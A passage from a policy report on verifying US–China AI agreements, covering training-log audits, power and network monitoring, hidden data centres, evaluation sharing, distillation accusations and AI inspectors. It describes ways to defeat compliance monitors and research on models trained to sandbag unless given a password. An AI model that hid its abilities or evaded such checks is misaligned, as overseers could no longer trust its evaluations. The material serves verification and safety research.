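3. The verifier picks segments at random, using a random number that didn't exist when the prover committed. *SciCheck* takes the number from the next entry in a public ledger. Two states could each commit to a secret number, reveal both and combine them, so that neither could control the result.
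4. The prover brings the records of those segments to the neutral data centre, where machines hash them again and compare the results with the earlier code.
5. The machines restore the starting weights, repeat the training steps on the same data, and measure how far the result lies from the recorded end weights. They allow for the tiny rounding differences that occur even in honest re-runs.
6. The verifier learns only whether each segment passed.

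A verifier needs to check only a small random sample of segments. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one, however long the training run is. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would catch false records with 96% probability even if only 0.1% were false. Someone hiding a serious training run would have to falsify a much larger share. If a secret job took 10% of the site's time and the operator disguised it as declared work, 30 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

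The re-runs would therefore need little computation. If the 90-day run were divided into 100,000 segments of about 78 seconds each, re-running 300 of them would take 0.3% of the original computation. A neutral data centre with 1,000 chips of the same kind could do this in about 27 days, and one with 10,000 chips in less than three. This assumes that a smaller cluster can reproduce the segments closely enough, which may be hard for the largest models.

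An accurate training log must also be linked to the model being evaluated. Otherwise, a state could log one model and show evaluators another. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a log of every training step, including a fingerprint of the weights that lets a verifier later match a copy of the model to a point in the log.

### Work that never entered the log

Random checks can only test segments that the prover recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), therefore separates checking declared computation from searching for undeclared computation, at both known and hidden data centres. At a known site, the verifier needs some evidence of what the chips are doing when the log records them as serving customers or sitting idle.

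The electric current a chip draws can indicate whether it is training a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that doesn't need examples of cheating. The verifier records the chip's current during permitted work and later raises an alarm when the current looks different. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The model in the test had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

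Kimpson also found a way to defeat the method. An operator can slip some training into the initial recording, so that the alarm treats training as normal. Adding about 90 seconds of training (18 five-second windows) to about 28 minutes of permitted work (340 windows) stopped the alarm from detecting one kind of hidden training. It still reacted to openly run training, so a verifier who tested it that way would have thought it was working. A verifier would have to supervise the initial recording as closely as the training itself, perhaps by re-running samples of the recorded work.

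A power meter for the whole building might detect training without a probe on every chip, which would be intrusive and expensive. Training on many chips alternates about once a second between heavy computing and lighter communication, which makes the power draw pulse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this pulse as it drifts, using only two meter readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. All the power data came from simulations, and other machines with a similar rhythm can cause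 false alarms.

Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving the building. The prover must later match every hash to declared work. The device also rewrites the parts of each message where someone could hide a signal, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one. The prover could still train a secret model inside but would struggle to get it out.

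Cankaya and colleagues found one large remaining gap, which exists because chips don't always give exactly the same answer twice. A verifier who re-runs a chatbot's replies therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips answering customers at full capacity, the operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would close the gap, and DeepSeek has released software meant to provide it with little loss of speed.

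### Two routes to trustworthy commitments

A commitment is only as trustworthy as the machine that produces it, because a compromised machine could hash a false log. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to make that machine trustworthy. The first uses *confidential computing*, a security feature that some AI chips already have. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware prevents even the computer's operator from accessing weights and other data. It also issues a signed statement of which software it has loaded, so a verifier who trusts the signature can trust the log.

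Harack and colleagues think this route could be in use quickly, since the chips exist. But NVIDIA's H100 leaves its memory and the direct links between chips unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a user still can't confirm which software controls the switches between chips, and training a large model depends on those switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates proposed methods for treaty verification, classifies cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D".

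Confidential computing's designers mostly had cloud customers in mind, which is a bigger problem for rival states. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about large models, does not cover physical attacks such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the chips. A cloud customer might accept that risk, but under a treaty the party suspected of cheating owns the data centre. The signatures also depend on the chip's manufacturer, so China would have to trust NVIDIA, and the United States would have to trust Huawei if Chinese data centres used its chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

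The second route leaves the AI chips as they are and puts new, simpler devices on the network cables. Engineers could build these devices with older manufacturing methods, perhaps in a factory that both states supervise. Harack and colleagues think the devices could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. They say nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network route would be at full scale.

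The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe follows this route and tries to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. The verifier's equipment calculates the hashes, and a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so each side can check the other's equipment. They haven't built a demonstration device, but expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group, describes a design that also avoids chips both sides must trust. Ordinary hardware does the heavy computation, while small devices that one side can secure alone do the critical jobs, such as comparing hashes and deciding what information may leave.

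### Six layers, mostly unfinished

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with older ones in a six-layer plan. Each layer should be able to detect cheating largely on its own, so an operator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would expose cheating | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | Some features exist; new ones would take several years |
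| Taps on the network | Devices compare data moving between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Designs and small pilots |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured activity doesn't match declared activity | Needs trusted computers for the re-runs | Single-chip tests and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | Could start now |
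| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other | Some people lie well | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal hidden work | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use |

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view of how ready the technology is. They think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG, the rule-enforcing hardware described earlier, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research. They also call a data centre that both rivals trust "a tall order".

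The verification methods that are ready rely mainly on people, and strong laboratory security would make those people harder to reach. The technical methods that might compensate are still unfinished. Official interviews and a narrow whistleblowing channel could still work under strict security, but only if the laboratory's own government protected the people who used them.

Progress since 2025 has been uneven. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with re-runs on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo, a hardware firm, has a commercial interest in such systems. It also publishes a status report, which Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises. The algorithms have improved considerably, but the security of the re-run servers, the installation of taps and the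 physical audits are all "not on track", and nobody has begun deliberately trying to break the re-run systems. Purely mathematical proofs aren't ready to replace the hardware. They still take a great deal of computation for AI, and Kimpson and colleagues mention a 2026 result in which a "hollow" model, using little computation, passed a proof meant to show that the declared model had produced the answers.

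### Chips outside the declared sites

None of this equipment helps with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are harder to find because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

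*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, because a smelter uses enough electricity to disguise a large data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 chips under the sea, but that it would be extremely hard to make the constant repairs a large training run needs there. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, but might also be easier to find.

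A cheater could also split the training run across smaller sites. The hypothetical site's 100,000 chips could be spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about five megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, to make this practical. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. That could work well for new chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips have no known owner, ten times as many as the hypothetical training run would need. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover them or limit what they can do.

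How much this matters depends on what the declaration is for. The 2025 treaty proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. About 320 of the hypothetical chips could reach that in 90 days, and they would fit in four shipping containers, so the ban looks nearly unenforceable against a determined state without very good chip tracking. Warning a rival about only the largest training runs is easier, since those are the hardest to hide.

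Better algorithms also make it harder to give warning. If they keep giving a threefold gain a year, the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated, a model as capable as the one in the example would need about 11,000 chips for 90 days after two years, instead of 100,000, and about 1,200 after four. The leading laboratories would have moved ahead by then, but a model that could help attack a power grid would still be dangerous, and a state could train it at a site that satellites would probably miss.

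### DeepSeek and the link between compute and ability

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is the best-known case in which people drew wrong conclusions about a rival from its compute. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, whose final training run used 2,048 H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. On the assumptions used above, the run comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the hypothetical run. The cluster would have drawn about two megawatts, too little for satellites to pick out reliably.

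V3 did at least as well on common tests as the original GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly five times as much as V3. An American official who ranked models by compute alone would have placed V3 far too low. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and at a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed would have fallen about sevenfold in that time. V3's efficiency was therefore roughly on trend, and the surprise was largely that a Chinese company had kept up. A rival that corrected a declared total for the average improvement would have been close for V3, although it could still miss a sudden jump.

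The timing also weakens the idea that more disclosure would have prevented the shock. DeepSeek had published its figures in December 2024, a month before R1 alarmed American investors and politicians. Some people didn't believe them. Alexandr Wang, who helped originate MAIM, said he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but offered no evidence. If he was right, export controls were leaking badly, and if DeepSeek was right, they were doing less than expected to slow China. These possibilities called for different responses, and a verified chip count would have helped Washington tell which was true.

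Even if DeepSeek's compute total had been verified, it would have excluded earlier research and experiments, as the company's report acknowledged. American agencies have since accused the company of training on answers from American models, which would improve a model without adding much to its own compute total. A useful declaration would therefore have to cover the final run, the experiments and the origin of the training data, which is much harder to check than the other two.

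### Whether the checking equipment could leak the weights

Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. This is nearly true of chip counts and a slow electricity meter. Re-running sampled segments of training is riskier because the record of each segment contains a complete copy of the model's weights, and a copy from late in training is almost the finished model. A company that submitted 300 segments would send hundreds of copies to a neutral data centre that its rival had helped to design. The data centre would therefore need SL5, a security level that RAND judged in 2024 was not yet possible.

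The official results would contain too little information to leak a model. Three hundred pass-or-fail verdicts contain 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains about eight trillion. A thief would need another way to get the weights out, such as a hidden transmitter, a tampered chip or a bribed guard. The MIRI design therefore isolates the computers used for re-runs from outside networks and uses very simple devices to control what leaves.

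Sensors can reveal more than their owners intend. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic. A probe that samples a chip's current ten million times a second might give a rival information about the model's capabilities. A building's meter that takes two readings a second would probably reveal little beyond when training started and stopped, though a saboteur would find that useful.

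Some devices could also do damage without stealing anything. All of a data centre's outside traffic would pass through the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, so anyone who secretly controlled it could cut the site off. Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A government that took MAIM-style threats seriously would probably want to be able to remove the equipment quickly, but its rival would see that as preparation for cheating.

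Delaying verification could reduce the danger to the weights. Harack and colleagues list the time between an activity and its verification as something states can negotiate. A company could commit to its training records and declare its total compute immediately, then send the chosen segments to the neutral data centre a year later, when the model had lost much of its commercial value. The rival would still be warned in time, and a state that lied would know it was likely to be caught when the segments were checked. But this would do little to reassure a government that expected the other side to gain a decisive advantage within the year.

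## Whether test results can be shared without sharing the capability

A government deciding whether to fear a new model wants to know what the model can do. Test results show this more directly than a verified compute total, which shows how large the training run was. The table orders the ways of sharing test results by how close the rival gets to the model. The last column estimates roughly how much data reaches the rival, counting each token (a word or part of a word) as 16 bits. The quantities of text are only examples.

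| Access | What the rival learns | What it must take on trust | What could leak | Amount that reaches the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | How the company says its model did | Almost everything | The news that a new approach works | About 10 bits for one percentage; at most 1,000 bits for 1,000 pass/fail results |
| Outside evaluator's report | A second opinion, with explanations | The evaluator's independence | Sample answers, hints about methods | About 1 million bits for 50 pages |
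| Joint test by both governments | Results its own staff saw | That the model isn't holding back | Full answers, test questions, testing techniques | 32 million bits for 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens |
| The rival's secret tests in a neutral data centre | Results the other side couldn't prepare for | The hardware, and that the model isn't holding back | Whatever the tests probe for | At most 1,000 bits for 1,000 pass/fail results |
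| Direct use | The answer to anything it asks | That no better model exists | Enough answers to train a copy | 160 billion bits for 10 billion tokens |

### From a published score to direct use

Companies already publish test scores when they release models. Scher and Thiergart think any developer could report its own results immediately, but that such reports provide very little confidence by themselves. A company can make its report more credible by also publishing the score of an older model that anyone can use. A rival can run the older model on the same tests, and if the scores match, the testing was probably competent, though the company could still be lying about the new model.

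An outside evaluator's report is more believable than the developer's because the evaluator doesn't sell the model. But an American evaluator that depends on an American company for access may not look very independent to Beijing, and the recent pledges to let evaluators work inside the companies wouldn't change that. Scher and Thiergart add that developers often modify a model between the outside test and the release.

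Governments have run joint tests, but only with friendly governments. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes reported on their tests of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. On 40 publicly available hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. In an American–Chinese version, officials from each country would read the answers the other country's models gave to questions about breaking into networks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint exercises may also require privileged access to the models and the testing systems, and that a hostile partner could compromise either.

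A more cautious version would have each government run the same tests on its own companies' models and exchange the results. The software for this exists, and an international network of government AI institutes has already run a trial with testing programs from Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing such programs is less risky than sharing techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. But each government would again be grading its own country's models.

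Secret tests in a neutral data centre can give a rival verified results while revealing much less of the capability than a joint exercise would. The prover brings a model that the rival can't copy, the rival brings tests that the prover hasn't seen, and only the grades leave the facility. The rival's tests get deeper access to the model than its officials would in a joint exercise, but nobody on its side reads the answers. The best reason to build such a facility is that it allows deeper access with a smaller leak.

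Using a model directly allows the freest testing, and millions of customers can do this with released models. But direct use also reveals information about the model itself. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that carefully chosen requests could extract the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The last layer is a tiny part of a model, but extracting it revealed a dimension of the design that OpenAI had kept secret.

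### Why the number of bits misleads

A thousand pass/fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, about one eight-billionth of the data in a one-terabyte model, so nobody could rebuild the model from them. Governments could safely exchange these results if the amount of information leaked were the only concern.

Even a short message can be very valuable to a rival. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase has 24 characters, or 192 bits. A rival who learned only that phrase from an evaluator's report would have gained far more than from 1,000 pass/fail grades, which take 1,000 bits.

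Scores alone can also give rivals a hint about how to build a capability. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning but published charts showing that results improved with more trial-and-error training and more time to think. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way. DeepSeek may well have been pursuing the idea already, and outsiders can't tell how much the charts helped. But a laboratory deciding whether to spend heavily on a method would find it useful to know that it has worked for someone else.

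Free-text answers carry the greatest risk of passing on capability, and a small number can be enough. In a 2025 experiment called s1, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected the written reasoning of Google's Gemini on 1,000 questions and trained an open Chinese model, Qwen2.5, on it. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. With an added method for making it think longer, the new model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics by up to 27%. Qwen2.5 was already strong, so the answers probably brought out ability it had rather than supplying all of it. But a rival with good models of its own could gain in the same way.

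A thousand test questions could give a rival a useful training set if it sees the answers, or a largely harmless list of grades if it doesn't. Even the grades have some value for development. Bucknall and colleagues note that a good measure of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a target, which is a separate risk from developers training on the questions.

### What Chinese companies allegedly took through ordinary access

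Someone with direct use of a model can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The American complaint is that Chinese companies do it secretly with American models, whose terms of service generally forbid it.

The accusations grew during 2026. In February, according to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Lawfare, Google reported a smaller case of 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Anthropic told lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22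 April and 5 June.

The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September. It covered campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out the same month. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That is roughly 850 exchanges per account on the busiest day, so software must have sent most of the prompts. The accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 a day.

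At the end of September, OpenAI accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and traced a core group to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anonymous sources later claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their newest models.

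These accusations of distillation are better supported on how the answers were collected than on whether they were used to train another model. A company can see in its own records that thousands of accounts are behaving like one customer, and it may be able to tell who runs them, but it can't see what happens to the answers afterwards. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data, and that similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the disclosures also don't measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The accusers also have a commercial interest, because Chinese companies sell competing models cheaply or give them away.

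China's government called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation is common in the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The government also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the claims to hold back Chinese AI. Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the state-run Global Times, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

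Others question whether American companies are in a position to complain. In covering Anthropic's first accusation, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data.

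These replies are mostly about fairness, and they don't settle how much distillation helps. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, doubted that abilities gained this way would last as American companies got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Some Chinese executives seem to think the gain is real. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned his researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026).

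Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total that first alarmed the company in February. Distillers can also switch to a less protected company or, as Tom's Hardware reports, buy records of other people's conversations.

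A rival can already collect answers from a released model, so the full answers from a joint government test would add very little. Washington and Beijing could therefore share full answers fairly freely when they test released models together. A rival has no other legal way to get full answers from an unreleased model, so its owner could safely share only grades.

### Whether the tested model is the real one, and whether it is trying

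A company could submit an older or weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the tested weights and the weights in use have the same hash to prevent this. An unbroken log of changes could show that a released model differs only slightly from the tested one, and evaluators could repeat some tests through the ordinary service after release. These checks would not reveal a better model that the state never declared. Spies might notice one from its economic or military effects, but Scher and Thiergart think that two of its most likely uses, AI research and hacking, would be hard to spot.

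Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to deal with. A high score on a secret test proves that a model has the ability being tested, because it couldn't pass otherwise, but a low score doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Harack and colleagues therefore treat every result as a lower bound. This makes tests much better suited to a state that wants to show its strength than to one that needs to prove its restraint to reassure a rival.

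A developer can train a model to underperform on tests. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that training could make a model hide selected abilities, including knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction as measured by a public test, unless the prompt contained a password. They could also make models aim for a particular score, so a state wouldn't have to submit a model with a suspicious score of zero. Guessing the password is impractical, since twelve random letters have about 10¹⁷ combinations and trying them all at a million a second would take about 3,000 years.

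Harack and colleagues fear that further training might not recover a well-hidden ability, because the model would show no trace of it for training to strengthen. Experiments so far are more encouraging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples of a task often restored the full ability, and sometimes also restored abilities locked behind a different password. The method was less reliable without good examples, which might be unavailable for tasks that no human expert can do.

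In 2025, researchers at the British AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested whether they could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, some of which held back, and another team tried to identify which ones. Questioning the models failed because those holding back imitated weaker models too well. Training on a single correct example consistently recovered their full performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That matters less for disclosure between states, because a worried government mainly wants to know the best that the model can do, whether or not someone tried to hide it.

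These results suggest that a rival's evaluators would need permission to train a copy of the model inside the neutral data centre as well as question it. The owner would have to let the rival's code alter the copy's weights, under controls that ensure the altered copy never leaves the data centre. Scher and Thiergart add that agreeing in advance on what code may run is complicated when the evaluators have to adapt their tests as they go.

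The rival could also compare test results with declared compute. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP scored about the same as models trained with a tenth as much, the rival would have good reason to ask for more tests. Harack and colleagues suggest a related method, in which evaluators use the company's secret training code to train small models on known data and estimate how good a large one should be. That might expose an artificially weak model, but it would also show how efficient the company's methods are, which the company would least like to share.

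Tests can underestimate a model's capabilities even when its owner is honest. Users often discover new abilities for months after a model's release, and a model may do far more when a developer connects it to other models. Evaluators with little time or computing power will miss some of these abilities. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out everything a sufficiently advanced system can do. An official result is therefore more useful as a lower bound on capability, ideally with a statement of how hard the evaluators tried.

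### Who checks the tests

The model's owner also has reason to be suspicious of the tests. Harack and colleagues describe a verifier who tests whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The one-bit answer could reveal a weakness in the military of the owner's country. Someone therefore has to check the rival's secret tests, and someone else has to check that reviewer's work.

If the model's owner could read the tests to check them for hidden purposes, it could also prepare the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues propose several partial solutions. Officials from neutral countries could read both sides' material. Both sides could write public programs that examine secret tests for hidden purposes, or randomly replace parts of a secret test with a public equivalent and check whether the test behaves as its author claimed. The author could also commit to a test before learning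 how the other side will examine it.

In a simple version of this, the verifier would submit hashes of 1,200 questions, all supposedly about hacking, and the owner would pick 200 at random to read. The other 1,000 would stay secret and become the test. If 60 of the 1,200 were really about military secrets, the owner would almost certainly find at least one. If only six were, the chance would be about 67%. The verifier could be shown only a single total for the whole test, which would hide the answers to a few planted questions. A spy would then have to plant many, and the random check would probably expose that.

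The owner can always refuse a test, but Harack and colleagues point out that a state rejecting a plainly harmless one would embarrass itself and might look guilty.

### Keeping the model and the test secret from each other

*Attested evaluation* is a test in which the hardware signs a statement of which model and which test it ran, so that someone elsewhere can trust the result. Researchers have tried it on a small scale. In a 2024 pilot, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, on a test in which neither side would see the other's material:

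1. Both parties reviewed the code that would run.
2. An NVIDIA chip with confidential computing confirmed that it had loaded that code.
3. Each party supplied its material in encrypted form, which only the protected hardware could open.
4. Only the agreed results came out.

The procedure worked, but the organisers used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions as stand-ins. The largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion weights. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA's protection covered one H100 chip at a time. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13. Newer chips can be protected as a group, but with the weaknesses already described.

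Christoph Schnabl and colleagues extended the idea in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Their prototype ran standard tests on Meta's open Llama 3.1 model inside protected hardware, and their design also lets a user confirm that the model answering later is one that passed. This guards against testing one model and using another, at least if the owner can't break into the hardware.

Mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. Tobin South and colleagues used them in 2024 to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score, but only for small models. The same year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang proved a single run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per answer. A thousand chips could then prove a thousand short answers in less than a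 day, which a government could afford. Tests in which a model works alone for hours produce far more text and would take much longer to prove. Even a valid proof that a model scored 20% would not show whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

### An inspector that answers only yes or no

The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would return only a "simple compliance verdict", limiting the leak to one bit per inspection. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar "evaluations bot" that both sides would build and trust to run long experiments on a model, including retraining it. They think the bot might take one to four years to develop.

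After an inspection, both sides could watch a technician wipe an AI inspector's memory, which can't be done with a human's. Harack and colleagues have considered human assessors who would also send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside the building. To protect the secrets, these assessors might have to avoid working for any state or AI company for years afterwards or, in extreme cases, live in isolation, though Harack and colleagues think few situations would justify isolation.

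The state under inspection helped to build the AI inspector and wouldn't accept one that it hadn't examined, so it would probably have a copy. It also controls the code that the inspector reads, so it could test deceptions on the copy in private until one worked. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper on automating checks of compliance with AI rules, describes a simpler failure, in which an automated inspector with incomplete information can pass a system that breaks the rules.

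Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is building a forbidden model, and the inspector passes 95% of honest states and 30% of cheating ones. If the rival passes, the government should lower its estimate to about 3%. But if rehearsal lets cheating states pass 95% of the time as well, the estimate stays at 10% and the inspection provides no information. Training the inspector on tricks that neither side knows in advance might help, but someone would have to invent those tricks.

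False alarms are also a problem. If each inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly failing an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly inspections is about 46%. The accused state would demand an explanation, but a one-bit verdict doesn't include one, and the accuser would have no supporting evidence to show its allies. Harack and colleagues would then call in human assessors to examine and judge the disputed material, so in practice a one-bit system would need a backup procedure that is slower and reveals more.

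A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close the model came to the limit. An inspector could instead report one of four levels, which takes two bits rather than one and would let a rival see capability rising steadily. The slightly larger leak seems worthwhile if the purpose is to give warning.

### Models that anyone can test

The United States can examine many of China's best models without any of this equipment. Tom's Hardware notes that many flagship Chinese models have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. American testers can query these models without limit, inspect their internals, and retrain them to uncover hidden abilities without China's permission.

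The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran such tests in 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reported that the American models performed better, especially at programming and hacking tasks. When the testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. The department also promotes American AI, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but researchers elsewhere can download the DeepSeek models and check the results for them.

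China has no equivalent access to the leading American models, because their makers keep the weights secret and don't offer their services in China. But if the distillation allegations are even partly true, Chinese companies use the models anyway. A few thousand questions are enough for a serious test, and the companies allegedly asked millions a day. So the Chinese government probably has a fair idea of what released American models can do, although it can't retrain them to look for hidden abilities.

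China could argue that its companies have already disclosed more than American ones and ask for something in return, such as secret tests of American models. American officials could reply that a company gives up less by releasing a model that is behind the leaders. But open weights show only the minimum that a Chinese laboratory could do on the day of release. They do not reveal the capabilities of its next model or of a version that the army has adapted. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models private, Washington would know much less about them and would need the same secret tests that Beijing might ask for now.

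## Whether better information calms a rival or provokes it

Trustworthy test results should calm a rival if they show that a programme is harmless. But they will sometimes show that it is dangerous, and a rival that had been willing to wait may then attack.

Take a government that suspects its rival is close to dominance in AI, meaning a lead so large that the rival could dictate terms to everyone else. The government would lose 100 if the rival got there. An attack that stopped the rival would cost 20, including any retaliation. With these invented numbers, the government attacks when

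suspicion × 100 > 20,

so its threshold is a suspicion of 20%.

A government that sees a 30% chance that its rival has a dangerous programme attacks if it learns nothing more. If the rival discloses everything truthfully, the government attacks only if it finds such a programme, so the chance of attack falls from 100% to 30%. A government that sees a 10% chance holds off if it learns nothing more, but attacks if full disclosure reveals a dangerous programme, so disclosure raises the chance of attack from zero to 10%. Disclosure therefore helps where suspicion is already high and can hurt where it is low. *p* − *q*, the amount by which disclosure lowers the risk of attack in the earlier comparison, can therefore be negative.

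The worried government gains from disclosure whether it makes an attack less likely or more likely. At 30% suspicion, disclosure lowers the government's average loss from 20 (a certain attack) to 6 (an attack in 30% of cases). At 10% suspicion, it lowers the loss from 10 (no attack) to 2 (an attack in 10% of cases). So a rival government's demand for disclosure is not evidence that disclosure would make peace more likely.

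### When silence looks like guilt

The example compares full disclosure with none, but in practice some states would disclose and others wouldn't. Suppose a state with a dangerous programme never discloses, and a state with a harmless one discloses only some of the time because it may also have methods to protect. The more often states with harmless programmes disclose, the more likely it is that a silent state has a dangerous one.

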